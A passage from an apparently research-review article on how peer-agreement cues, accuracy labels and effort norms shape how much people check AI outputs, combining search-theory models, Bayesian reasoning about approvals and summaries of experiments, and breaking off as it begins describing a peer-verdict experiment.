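# Social cues and human effort when reviewing AI outputs for errors

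## What reviewers are shown and how their checking is measured

Organisations that use AI systems to draft letters, read scans or write code often ask a person to review each output before anyone acts on it. The reviewer decides whether to accept, correct or reject the output. Reviewers rarely have time to check everything, and their screen may show hints about what is worth checking, such as how many colleagues accepted the same answer or how often the system has been right in the past. Researchers in psychology, economics and human-computer interaction study whether these hints change how much reviewers check and how many errors they catch.

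An adviser in a grants office might review an AI assistant's draft reply to an applicant who asked about a deadline. The draft says, "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday," with a link to the notice underneath. Next to the draft, the adviser sees "9 of 10 reviewers accepted this answer" or "This system is 95% accurate". She can send the reply now or open the notice first.

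The drafted sentence is an example from *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which studies how people scrutinise chatbot answers in real conversations. The paper distinguishes wording that suggests authority, such as "official notice", from material that a reader can inspect, such as the link. Both labels on the adviser's screen are more like the wording than the link. They contain nothing about Friday, but they can change whether she thinks opening the notice is worth a minute of her time.

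### Five kinds of cue

Her screen could carry any of five kinds of information about the draft:

- other reviewers' verdict on this very output ("9 of 10 reviewers accepted this answer")
- other reviewers' acceptance rate over many outputs ("Reviewers accept 91% of this system's answers")
- the AI's accuracy rate ("This system is 95% accurate")
- the earlier reviewers' accuracy rate ("Reviewers make the right call 93% of the time")
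- the effort that other people made ("Most reviewers open the source before deciding").

An agreement cue is information about how other people judged the output under review, or how often they accept the AI's outputs. An accuracy cue is a stated rate at which the AI or its earlier reviewers have been right. An effort norm is information about how much work other people put into the same task.

Agreement cues and accuracy cues are easy to confuse because both are usually shown as a high percentage. Any software that logs button presses can display an acceptance rate, but an accuracy rate requires someone to establish the right answers for at least a sample of outputs and compare the outputs with them. The accuracy rate is still an average, so a system that is right 95% of the time overall may do much worse on one kind of detail, such as deadlines.

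How the adviser should interpret the other numbers depends on how much effort her colleagues made. Nine acceptances are stronger evidence that a sentence is correct if her colleagues opened the notice than if they only judged that the sentence sounded plausible. An effort norm can also affect her more directly, by showing her what is customary in the office. Simply knowing that others are on the same task may lead to social loafing, which means putting in less effort because others share the work.

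### Why a high acceptance rate is not a high accuracy rate

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are right and 100 wrong, and reviewers decide on them as follows.

| | AI output right | AI output wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 870 | 40 (over-reliance) | 910 |
| Reviewer rejects | 30 (under-reliance) | 60 | 90 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Over-reliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, which happens 40 times here. Under-reliance is rejecting an output that is right, which happens 30 times. Some papers, such as *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), call these two mistakes misuse and disuse. An escaped error is an error that remains in the finished work after review. The table implies 40 of these, provided that reviewers correctly repair the 60 wrong outputs they rejected and do not damage the 30 right ones they rejected. But Gaube, Langer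 and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that overseers sometimes introduce inaccuracies of their own. The number of escaped errors can therefore differ from the number of decisions to accept a wrong output.

Reviewers missed two in every five errors in this table, yet three percentages they might see from it look reassuring. The acceptance rate is 91%, the AI's accuracy is 90%, and the reviewers' own accuracy is 93%, since they made the right call on 870 plus 60 outputs.

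Now let the reviewers stop checking and accept everything. The acceptance rate climbs to 100%. The AI's accuracy stays at 90%, the reviewers' accuracy slips only to 90%, and all 100 errors escape. In general, if *p* is the AI's accuracy, *a* the share of right outputs that reviewers accept and *w* the share of wrong outputs that they accept, then

acceptance rate = *a* × *p* + *w* × (1 − *p*).

When *a* and *w* are both 1, the acceptance rate is 100% for any *p*. The acceptance rate matches the AI's accuracy only if reviewers make no mistakes or their mistakes in the two directions cancel out. In the table they nearly do (40 against 30), which is why 91% is so close to 90%.

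Something like the careless case occurs among ordinary chatbot users. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), participants often agreed with an answer without viewing its references, even with systems such as Qwen, whose references were less accurate. The rate at which such users accept answers would mostly reflect how plausible the answers sounded.

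### Checking effort and its measures

Checking effort is the time, clicks, searches or comparisons a reviewer uses to test an output against evidence. Time spent rereading the draft for tone does not count. Researchers cannot observe testing directly, so they rely on indirect measures, all of them incomplete.

Time is the simplest measure to collect and the hardest to interpret. A reviewer who takes two minutes may be comparing sources or answering the phone. Short times are also ambiguous. *To Believe or Not To Believe*, which compared tools that help people judge AI answers, used time to measure the burden on users, so it counted faster judgments as a benefit. In a study of checking, a fast judgment could mean that the reviewer had stopped looking. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, advises researchers to report time alongside accuracy, because time alone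 does not show that reviewers were thinking.

Clicks are a more direct measure of checking. The study of chatbot references logged how often people hovered over a reference and how often they clicked it. Both rates were below 25% on every system. On ChatGPT, the hover rate was about 22% and the click rate about 12%. Trattner stresses that opening a page does not mean reading and understanding it. A hover may also be just an accidental movement of the cursor.

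Reviewers who run their own searches are going beyond the sources the AI supplied. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment on how a language model's expressions of uncertainty affect its users, logged whether participants followed the model's links or ran their own internet searches. It recorded agreement with the model, time and accuracy as separate outcomes, and asked participants which resources they had used. Few studies record all of these separately, and results would be easier to compare if more did. Trattner's list of behavioural measures also includes the diversity of the sources people open and the comparisons they make between them.

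When the evidence is a fixed set of records, experimenters can count how many items a reviewer looks up and see whether they include the one that exposes the error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, did this in a simulation whose reviewers appear to have been prompted AI models, not people. Some reviewers were told that the drafts had a 3% error rate, when the true rate was 30%. With this false cue, reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, compared with none of 40 when the stated rate was true, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases instead of none. Reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it, and all 16 escaped errors came from reviews where they never looked at such a line. The false cue therefore let errors through only by reducing how much reviewers checked. Experiments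 with people are needed to find out whether they behave the same way, but the simulation shows that recording lookups can reveal whether errors escaped because reviewers didn't check, which an acceptance rate can't show.

Self-report is the easiest measure to collect and covers the widest range of settings. *Alignment Debt* (2025) separately measured whether people say they verify AI outputs at all and how many sources they say they consult when they do. These answers describe what people remember or believe about their habits, and may not match a log of what they did on a given occasion.

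### How checking differs from trust, acceptance and detection

Suppose the notice in the grants office gives Thursday, and four advisers each receive the draft that gives Friday. Ana has a low opinion of chatbots, but she has forty messages waiting and sends the reply without opening the notice. Ben trusts the assistant but opens the notice anyway, as he always does with dates, and changes Friday to Thursday. Carla searches for four minutes, finds last year's notice, which did give Friday, and sends the reply. Dev rejects the draft without opening any source because the phrasing seems odd to him.

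A record of who accepted the draft groups Ana with Carla, although one of them did no checking and the other did the most. It also groups Ben with Dev, although Ben was the only one of the four who detected what was wrong. Dev kept the wrong date from reaching the applicant but could not have supplied the right one. A trust questionnaire would show Ana as a sceptic, yet she let the error through.

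Research on automation has long distinguished trust, an attitude towards a tool, from reliance, the behaviour of acting on its output. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) applies the distinction to lawyers, whose professional duties concern conduct. Under Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's guidance on generative AI, the proper amount of independent verification depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may do less where prior testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. Tested performance is thus a kind of accuracy cue that can justify a lighter check, regardless of how the lawyer feels about the tool.

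Survey evidence also suggests that trust poorly predicts checking. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, asked 153 people, most of them students and frequent chatbot users, how much they trust a chatbot's answers and whether they double-check before acting on them. The correlation was .01, with a 95% confidence interval from −.15 to .17. The study used a single question for each attitude or habit and did not observe anyone checking. When Pyae removed five respondents who had given identical answers throughout, the correlation moved to −.12, still not statistically significant. A weak tendency for more trusting people to check less is therefore possible, though a strong one is unlikely.

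### What studies of AI advice record

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people handle false information from conversational AI while working on a task. It sorts outcomes into scepticism (recognising that a response may be inaccurate or need checking), verification (checking the response against at least one other source) and reliance (whether the response affects the decision). It also divides verification into attempts and successes, which is the difference between Carla and Ben.

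All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, six also examine verification, and two examine scepticism. The six verification studies differ in what they measure. For an experiment by Kim and colleagues on uncertain wording in medical answers, the table lists the behavioural outcomes as self-reported reliance and the accuracy of the answers. Liu and colleagues instead analysed interaction logs from 77 people working with a language model that had misinformation planted in its responses. The people who over-relied most tended to paste whole paragraphs and skip the initial reading of the task, which a count of final answers would not have shown.

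Researchers therefore often infer how much people checked from which answers they accepted. If fewer people accept wrong answers after a warning or a source link is added, researchers conclude that people checked more. But the same result could occur if people became warier of all answers, as Dev did, and rejected right ones along with wrong ones. Greater scepticism also does not always change people's decisions. Blanchard and colleagues cite an intervention by Spearing and colleagues that made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation.

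The gap is even wider for social cues, because no study in the table showed people what other users had decided. The manipulations included explanations, source links, disclaimers, highlighted words and politeness, and one study told users how accurate the AI was in a given context. Most participants were also ordinary users or students, who do not answer for errors in the way a professional reviewer does, so the stakes (the harm from a missed error, to the reviewer or to others) were probably low for many of them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) makes a related criticism, that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial verification tasks and proxy measures.

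### Why oversight depends on checking

Courts already treat skipped checks as a professional failing. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers in 2023 over a filing with citations that an AI system had fabricated. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) goes further and makes human review a safeguard, requiring that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on outputs, which the Act calls automation bias, and override the system.

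Being able to override an AI's outputs helps little if the reviewer can't tell which ones to override. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, gives the hypothetical example of a diagnostic system that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. A doctor who overrides the system whenever her own impression differs could easily make the results worse. She is more likely to improve on the system if she checks its diagnosis against evidence such as the scan or the patient's record, which takes effort.

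Article 14 does not apply yet. A 2026 amending law, published on EUR-Lex, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The October 2026 update of *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing on the timetable, lists late technical standards as one reason for the postponement.

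For most systems, the Article does not specify how much checking is required. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database, it requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The Article does not specify whether a second person who has seen the first person's verdict can verify the match "separately".

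## Theory: how much checking a cue justifies

A reviewer who believes that one draft in a hundred is wrong has less reason to check than a reviewer who believes that one in ten is wrong. How much less depends on how long errors take to find and how much harm they do. A simple model of search uses these quantities to give the number of minutes a reviewer should spend checking, given her beliefs. Real people may do something else, but experimenters need a standard like this to judge whether a cue has led reviewers to check too little or only to stop wasting time.

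### Checking as a search

The mathematics dates from the Second World War, when the US Navy needed to find submarines. Richardson's *Search Theory* (1986) traces the field to Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in the Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group. They assumed that the chance of having found a target rises with effort along an exponential curve, and Koopman (1957) worked out how a searcher should distribute limited effort. *Counting the Bandages* applies the same curve to people who check AI drafts.

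Suppose that the adviser in the grants office is looking for a mistake in a draft and has no idea where it might be. If there is one, her chance of finding it in the next minute is the same however long she has already looked. Her chance of having found it after *V* minutes is then

*s*(*V*) = 1 − exp(−*V*/κ),

where κ is the average time she takes to find a mistake that is there. With κ = 5, she would find 63% of mistakes in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen.

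The model needs three more quantities: *q*, the error rate she believes the AI to have; *c*, the cost of an escaped error; and *R*, the cost of repairing an error she finds. It expresses both costs in minutes of work, so that she can add them to her checking time. Her expected total is

*V* + *q* × [*s*(*V*) × *R* + (1 − *s*(*V*)) × *c*].

She should go on checking for as long as another minute prevents more than a minute of expected loss. After *V* minutes, another minute prevents *q*(*c* − *R*)/κ × exp(−*V*/κ), which has fallen to exactly one when

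*V*\* = κ ln(*q*(*c* − *R*)/κ).

If the formula gives a negative number, she should not check at all. This happens whenever *q* is below κ/(*c* − *R*), the break-even error rate.

If κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600 (an escaped error takes ten hours to fix), the break-even rate is 5/590, or 0.85%. A believed error rate of 10% justifies 12.3 minutes of checking, and a rate of 1% justifies 0.8 minutes.

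Now suppose the label on her screen shows "99% accurate", but the system is wrong in 10% of drafts of this kind. She checks for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and escaped errors rise from 0.85% of drafts to 8.5%. Her manager sees her finish each draft about 12 minutes sooner, but including the time later lost to the extra errors, each draft takes 33.5 minutes more than it would have with a correct label.

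Overestimating the error rate does less harm. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and she believes the rate is 10%, she spends 11.5 minutes too long on each draft but catches a few more errors, for a net loss of 7 minutes. In general, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor *m* loses κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes per draft, as long as she still does some checking.

True cues also reduce checking, but this need not be harmful. For a reviewer with correct beliefs, escaped errors stay at 0.85% whether the AI is wrong in 2%, 10% or 30% of drafts, because she adjusts her checking to match. A better AI with an accurate label therefore saves her time, but just as many errors escape until the AI's error rate falls below break-even and she stops checking. To show that reduced checking after an accuracy cue is a problem, a study also has to compare the stated rate with the true one.

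An organisation needs a lot of evidence before it can honestly tell reviewers not to check. *Counting the Bandages* calculates that auditors in this example would have to examine 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below break-even.

### Stakes and expertise

The table applies the formula to reviewers with different stakes and search speeds. In every row, the AI is wrong in 10% of drafts. A true cue indicates that rate, and a false cue indicates 1%.

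| Reviewer | Minutes with true cue | Minutes with false cue | Escaped errors with true cue | Escaped errors with false cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example (κ = 5, *c* = 600) | 12.3 | 0.8 | 0.85% | 8.5% |
| High stakes (κ = 5, *c* = 6,000) | 23.9 | 12.4 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| Low stakes (κ = 5, *c* = 60) | 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Fast searcher (κ = 2, *c* = 600) | 6.8 | 2.2 | 0.34% | 3.4% |
| Slow searcher (κ = 10, *c* = 600) | 17.7 | 0 | 1.7% | 10% |

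The formula multiplies the error rate by the time lost to an error, so losing ten times as much time offsets an error rate one-tenth as high. A reviewer who believes the error rate is 1% and would lose 6,000 minutes to an error checks for 12.4 minutes, almost exactly as long as one who believes it is 10% and would lose 600 minutes.

Even at high stakes, a false cue shortens checking by the same 11.5 minutes (κ ln 10) and multiplies escaped errors by ten. Fewer errors escape than at ordinary stakes, but each one does ten times as much harm.

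At low stakes, the cue does not change how much a reviewer checks, because checking was already not worth the time. So if participants in an experiment have only a few pence to lose from a wrong answer, a finding that the cue did not affect checking may be weak evidence about professionals.

In this model, expertise means a smaller κ. The same cue cuts the expert's checking time by 4.6 minutes and that of the reviewer in the starting example by 11.5. When both put the chance of an error at 10%, the expert checks for less time because she needs less time to find most errors. When both put it at 1%, she checks for longer because she finds more per minute, and the slow searcher doesn't check at all. A short checking time is therefore ambiguous unless researchers also know how quickly the person finds errors.

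Experts may also believe cues less. Someone who has reviewed a thousand drafts has her own estimate of the error rate, and a label may barely change it. That would be a difference in *q*, which researchers can distinguish from a difference in search speed by asking reviewers how often they think the AI is wrong.

### What the search model assumes

The exponential curve suits a reviewer who looks around without a plan. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* compares this kind of search with a perfectly regular sweep. With enough effort to cover the area once, random search finds 63% of targets and the sweep finds all of them. Real searches usually fall between the two. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered the exponential assumption fairly realistic for many military uses but unsuitable for others, and extended Koopman's theory so that it no longer required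 the assumption.

A reviewer with a checklist is closer to the regular sweep. Suppose that comparing every fact in a draft with its source takes ten minutes and always exposes the error. Every minute is then as valuable as every other, so she should complete the list or not start it, and the break-even error rate is 10/590, or 1.7%. If she believes 10%, she checks everything and no errors escape. If a false label leads her to believe 1%, she checks nothing and all of them do. A checklist thus gives better protection with a true cue and worse protection with a false one. (The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* also checked everything or nothing in nearly every review.)

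One result survives any change in the shape of the curve: a reviewer who believes too low an error rate never checks more, and never lets fewer errors through, than she would with the correct rate. The exact minutes are less robust, and they depend on several other assumptions:

- A draft contains at most one error that matters. If there are several, a reviewer who has found one still has others to find, and κ understates the time she needs.
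- The reviewer searches for the full *V*\* minutes even if she finds an error early. If she stops at the first one, escaped errors are no longer constant. They come to 0.84% of drafts when the AI is wrong 2% of the time and 0.60% when it is wrong 30% of the time.
- Repairs work. If one repair in five leaves the error in place, 2.9% of drafts go out wrong in the starting example instead of 0.85%.
- She never mistakes a right output for a wrong one. False alarms add repair time, and a needless repair can introduce a new error.

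The model also treats κ as fixed, although rare errors may be harder to find. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so verifying a very accurate system can take more effort than verifying a less accurate one. If κ doubled from 5 to 10 as the error rate fell to 1%, the break-even rate would rise to 1.7%, and the reviewer would stop checking and miss every remaining error.

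Finally, the model counts only the time a reviewer spends checking, not the delay this causes for every other case in a long queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this delay and finds that reviewers should ignore outputs below a threshold of perceived risk, and that the threshold rises with congestion. In its example, the threshold rises from about 11% to 33% when risky outputs become more common, so reviewers become more selective just when more outputs need a careful look. Training on automation bias would not help much because bias doesn't cause this selectivity, but shorter queues might help.

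### What an approval is worth

An accuracy cue gives the reviewer *q* directly. With an agreement cue, the reviewer has to work out *q* from other people's verdicts on the draft. They can do this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Suppose she first believes that 10% of drafts are wrong, and that her colleagues reject 60% of wrong drafts and 5% of right ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 are wrong, and a colleague accepts 40 of them. The other 900 are right, and the colleague accepts 855. Of the 895 accepted drafts, 40 are wrong, so one approval lowers the chance of an error from 10% to 4.5%. Each further independent approval multiplies the odds of an error by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. The minutes in the table are based on the costs and search speed in the starting example.

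| Approvals on the draft | Chance that it is wrong | Checking justified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 12.3 minutes |
| One | 4.5% | 8.3 minutes |
| Two, independent | 1.9% | 4.1 minutes |
| Three, independent | 0.8% | none |
| Three, of which two are copies | 4.5% | 8.3 minutes |

A colleague who copies an earlier approval adds no evidence, because he would have approved the draft whether it was right or wrong. If the adviser mistakes three such approvals for independent ones, she skips a check that was worth 8.3 minutes, and 4.5% of these drafts go out wrong instead of 0.85%.

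The label in her office, "9 of 10 reviewers accepted this answer", is even harder to interpret. If all ten reviewers judged independently, the chance of an error is about 0.06%. If nine of them copied a single approval and only the tenth judged independently, the evidence amounts to one approval and one rejection, and the chance of an error is 36%. The rejection counts heavily because colleagues reject wrong drafts twelve times as often as right ones. The same label can therefore justify either ignoring the draft's source or examining it very carefully.

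The value of an approval as evidence also depends on the effort behind it. In the search model with κ = 5, a colleague needs about 4.6 minutes to catch 60% of errors. A colleague who looks for only one minute catches 18%, and his approval lowers the chance of an error from 10% to just 8.7%. This is a problem for organisations that show agreement cues to everyone, because reviewers who see the cue check less. Their approvals then contain less information but still raise the count that the next reviewer sees.

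### Copies, cascades and shared blind spots

Copying others can be rational. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys three decades of research on people who decide in turn and see what others chose but not why. In the simplest model, each person receives a private clue that is right more often than not, then chooses whether to adopt or reject something. The first person follows her clue. If the second makes the same choice, the third should make it too, even when his own clue points the other way, because the two earlier choices together are stronger evidence than his one clue. Everyone after him is in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade. People in a cascade choose regardless of their private clues, so their choices give others no new information.

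Suppose that each clue is right 70% of the time. If the first two people both adopt, there is about a 75% chance that adopting is the right choice. After a hundred more people adopt, the chance is still about 75%. If everyone could see the clues as well as the choices, the group would become almost certain of the right answer. In AI review, this is a reason to record each reviewer's verdict before showing her anyone else's, or to show her what earlier reviewers found when they checked.

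Bikhchandani and colleagues add that cascades become more likely when people must spend resources to get their own clue, as reviewers must spend time. They give the example of transplant patients who refuse good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them. Because cascades rest on so little information, a small amount of new public evidence can end one. A single colleague who posts the relevant line of the source might be enough.

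Partial copying also limits what a crowd can reveal. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) notes that when signals are all correlated by at least some minimum amount, a person can learn only a limited amount from them, even if there are infinitely many. For equally precise, normally distributed signals with a correlation of ρ between each pair, the limit is the information in 1/ρ independent signals. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of colleagues provides less information than two independent colleagues would.

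Reviewers' verdicts can be correlated even if they never see each other's, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose the 60% of errors that colleagues catch are obvious to all of them, and they all miss the other 40%. After three separate approvals, a draft then has a 4.9% chance of containing an error, slightly higher than after one approval, because the second and third reviewers catch no further errors but reject a few correct drafts. Keeping verdicts secret stops reviewers from copying each other, but it doesn't help with errors they all miss. To catch those, an organisation needs reviewers with different knowledge or different sources.

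The reviewer may also share blind spots with the AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats her own impression and the AI's answer as independent when they overlap. She counts the shared part twice and mistakes agreement for corroboration. Our adviser would do this if she remembered last year's deadline, the AI had drawn on last year's notice, and the match reassured her.

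Copying can also make a majority vote unreliable. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) describes a hypothetical literature in which some papers repeat an AI's answer and the rest are careful. Once enough papers copy, the majority is right only when the AI is. Similarly, in a large group of reviewers who reject 60% of wrong outputs when they check, most will accept a wrong output if more than a sixth of the group accept it without checking.

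However, participants in the experiment in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) performed better when they could observe other people's actions, despite the opportunities for herding and free riding. Those actions added no information, because participants could already see all the relevant data. The finding is about the quality of people's choices, not how hard they examined the data. It suggests that watching others can help people who struggle to use the evidence they have, a benefit that a model of ideally rational reviewers leaves out.

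### When reviewers share responsibility

Organisations sometimes add a second reviewer for safety. Suppose two people search the same draft independently for *V*₁ and *V*₂ minutes. They both miss an error with probability exp(−(*V*₁ + *V*₂)/κ), the same as one person who searches for *V*₁ + *V*₂ minutes.

If two reviewers each bear the full loss from an escaped error, each wants their total checking to reach *V*\* and then stop, so a minute spent by one replaces a minute of the other's. Together they spend 12.3 minutes, perhaps 6.2 each, and 0.85% of drafts still go out wrong. The second reviewer halves the first one's work but doesn't make the drafts any safer. If both checked for 12.3 minutes as though they were alone, only 0.07% of drafts would go out wrong. The word "separately" in the EU rule on biometric identification could make a large difference if it means that each person checks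 as though alone.

Now let each bear half of the loss. Each of them stops when another minute prevents one minute of *their own* expected loss, so the total becomes

*V*₁ + *V*₂ = κ ln(*q*(*c* − *R*)/2κ),

or 8.9 minutes. Escaped errors double to 1.7%. In general, *n* reviewers who each bear 1/*n* of the loss let through *n* times as many errors as one reviewer who bears all of it. Ten of them would spend 0.8 minutes between them and let through 8.5%. With twelve, nobody checks.

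This is social loafing that results from calculation. Psychologists also observe loafing in laboratories, where people may do it for other reasons. The derivation assumes that each reviewer knows how much the other is checking. Wrong guesses can make the problem worse, because neither looks if each believes the other has already done a full check. The derivation also assumes that their searches are independent, but two people who both start with the most suspicious sentence duplicate some work, and two who split the draft find more than the formula predicts. If concentration fades after a few minutes, two fresh reviewers may also do better than one tired one.

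In *Attention and Social Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2026) tested a related prediction. Standard economic models of costly attention imply that a person who expects to see a colleague's answer should pay less attention to the problem when the colleague is more accurate. Many of these models predict an extreme choice, in which she either works out the answer herself and ignores the colleague, or relies on the colleague and doesn't look at the problem at all.

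Their 393 participants had to decide whether a grid of 225 balls contained more orange or more purple ones. They knew they would then see an earlier participant's guess, and whether that person had been paid $1.25 or $0.05 per correct answer. The better-paid peers had been right 69% of the time and the others 63%. Participants spent about 32 seconds on the grid when they expected a guess from a well-paid peer and 26 seconds when they expected one from a badly paid peer, the reverse of the prediction. Their first guesses, made before they saw the peer's, were about equally accurate in both conditions.

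The study measured attention directly as well as whether people changed their answers, so it is more informative about checking than most studies. The reversal may be an accident of the design, because participants had done practice rounds at the same pay as their peer and may have kept up the same effort. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers finely adjust their checking to their colleagues' reliability. Only 55% of participants expected the better-paid group to be more accurate. People also mixed the two sources of information. Among those who had spent at least ten seconds on the grid and whose peer disagreed, about 20% switched to the peer's answer.

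Reviewers may bear no loss from errors. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models academic referees who gain from appearing to do a review. In the model, once AI can write a sufficiently plausible report, people who would have declined the invitation accept it and submit the AI's text. The number of willing referees jumps, and the share who read the paper drops. An editor who counted reports would wrongly conclude that reviewing had improved, and an office that counts approvals could make the same mistake.

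### Reviewers who can also do the task themselves

The search model starts once a draft has arrived. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) also models the earlier choice of whether to use the AI at all. A worker chooses a probability *d* of delegating the task and an amount *s* of verification effort, and redoes the task herself if she detects an error. One detection curve in the paper is 1 − exp(−α*s*), which has the same shape as the search model's curve, with α in place of 1/κ. The main example uses a similar curve that is easier to calculate with, 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*).

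A rational worker then does the task by hand, delegates it and checks, or delegates it without checking. Small differences between workers can lead them to different choices. In the paper's main example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to her. Delegating without checking therefore lowers the expected value of her result by 1.4 units. If she is poor at checking, she does all of the task by hand when it takes slightly less than 1.4 units of effort, and delegates all of it without checking when it takes slightly more.

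Checking can also respond sharply to beliefs about the AI's accuracy. For a worker in this example with α = 0.2 and a task cost of 2.5 units, the first unit of checking effort costs 1 unit. It returns benefits at a rate of 1.12 if she knows that the AI is right 65% of the time. If she believes the AI is right 70% of the time, the rate is 0.96 and she stops checking. The resulting loss is small because she was checking only lightly before, but she overestimated the AI by only five percentage points. Across workers, Huang and colleagues find that overestimating the AI enlarges the group whose work gets worse with AI.

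The search model cannot represent one effect of underestimating the AI's accuracy: workers who think the AI is poor do more of the work by hand. A reviewer who sees a low accuracy figure might likewise reject the draft and write her own without testing anything. Checking could then be highest for systems of middling accuracy, where the draft is good enough to keep but not to trust without checking.

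The paper also separates the worker's interests from her employer's. In the example, success is worth 26 units more than failure to the employer and 14 more to the worker, and the employer subtracts only 30% of the worker's effort from its own payoff. A worker with correct beliefs will then often check less than the employer would like. Similarly, in the search model, a reviewer who bears a tenth of the loss checks for 0.8 minutes, as long as one who bears all of it but believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value. Researchers who observe little checking cannot tell from that alone whether the reviewer trusts the AI too much or has too little to lose.

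Correcting the label helps reviewers who were misinformed, but not those who have little at stake. Huang and colleagues show that more workers check when they are paid for visible verification, though workers paid to click on sources may do so without reading them. A more accurate AI can even reduce the quality of the final work, because people who are bad at checking may delegate to it.

The paper illustrates the model with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician was right on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases, and the AI in 36.8%. With the AI, the clinician was right on all 14 in 39.5% of cases and took about a third less time. Under the model, these results imply that the clinician detected only 9% of the AI's errors. Nobody observed the clinician checking, so the 9% is inferred from answers and times, and it holds only if the model's assumptions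 do. Huang and colleagues present the example as a way to connect data to the model, not as a test of it.

### Informational and normative influence

So far, other people's behaviour has mattered only as evidence about the draft or as a substitute for the reviewer's own effort. Social psychologists distinguish informational influence, in which people follow others because those others may know something, from normative influence, in which they follow others to fit in or avoid disapproval. Bikhchandani and colleagues make a similar distinction between convergence that comes from learning and convergence that comes from rewards, sanctions or a direct benefit of acting alike, and note that most real cases combine the two.

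In the search model, normative influence reduces the adviser's gain from catching an error. Suppose she expects an awkward conversation whenever she rejects something that nine colleagues accepted, and would give up 295 minutes of work to avoid that conversation. Her gain from catching an error then falls from 590 minutes to 295, although her estimate of the error rate is unchanged. As a result, she checks for 8.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and twice as many errors escape.

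For effort norms, the two kinds of influence can have opposite effects. "Most reviewers open the source before deciding" may lead a reviewer to open it too, because she doesn't want to be the careless one. But if she learns that colleagues have already opened the source for *this* draft and approved it, their work replaces some of hers, so she has reason to check less. Designers who want such a message to encourage checking should therefore refer to what people do on their own drafts.

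What an organisation should do about under-checking depends on its cause. Better information about how independent the approvals were will help a reviewer who has overestimated them as evidence. A reviewer who knows the approvals are worthless as evidence but accepts the draft to avoid a dispute will not benefit from that information, though she might check more if her colleagues could not see her verdict.

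### Predictions that experiments can test

The theory yields predictions about checking itself, so a fair test needs time, lookups or searches as well as the final decision:

1. Checking falls with the stated error rate in equal steps for equal ratios. Going from 10% to 5% removes as many minutes as going from 4% to 2%, as long as some checking remains.
2. A cue that understates the error rate raises escaped errors, and does so by reducing checking. Reviewers who look equally hard should catch equally many errors whatever the label says. If they don't, the cue is also affecting how they judge what they find.
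3. Higher stakes increase checking but do not shrink the number of minutes that a cue removes. At very low stakes the cue has no effect.
4. The same cue removes fewer minutes from people who find errors quickly, provided that they believe it as much as others do.
5. Independent approvals reduce checking more than copied ones. If reviewers respond equally to both after learning which are which, they are neglecting correlation or responding to social pressure.
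6. Reviewers check less as their share of the loss falls, and less when they learn that someone else has checked the same output thoroughly.
7. If the influence is informational, a cue changes the error rate that reviewers report as well as their checking. If it is normative, checking changes while the reported error rate stays put, and the effect weakens when verdicts are private.

The third and fourth predictions concern combinations of factors, so testing them together requires an experiment that randomly varies the cue and the stakes among reviewers of known skill and records how much each reviewer checks. For a peer-agreement cue, the experimenter would also have to control how independent the earlier verdicts were and give the reviewers that information.

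## Experiments that show how others judged the AI's answer

Seeing whether colleagues agreed with the AI could make a reviewer check its answer less, because they seem to have done the work already, or more, because one of them disagreed. Several experiments have shown people an AI's answer together with other verdicts on the same question. Nearly all recorded whether participants accepted the answer, but only a few also recorded time or other signs of effort.

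### A peer's verdict next to the AI's

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three preregistered experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Every review came with an AI model's answer, which was right for 15 of the 20. Participants usually lost five cents of their bonus for each mistake.

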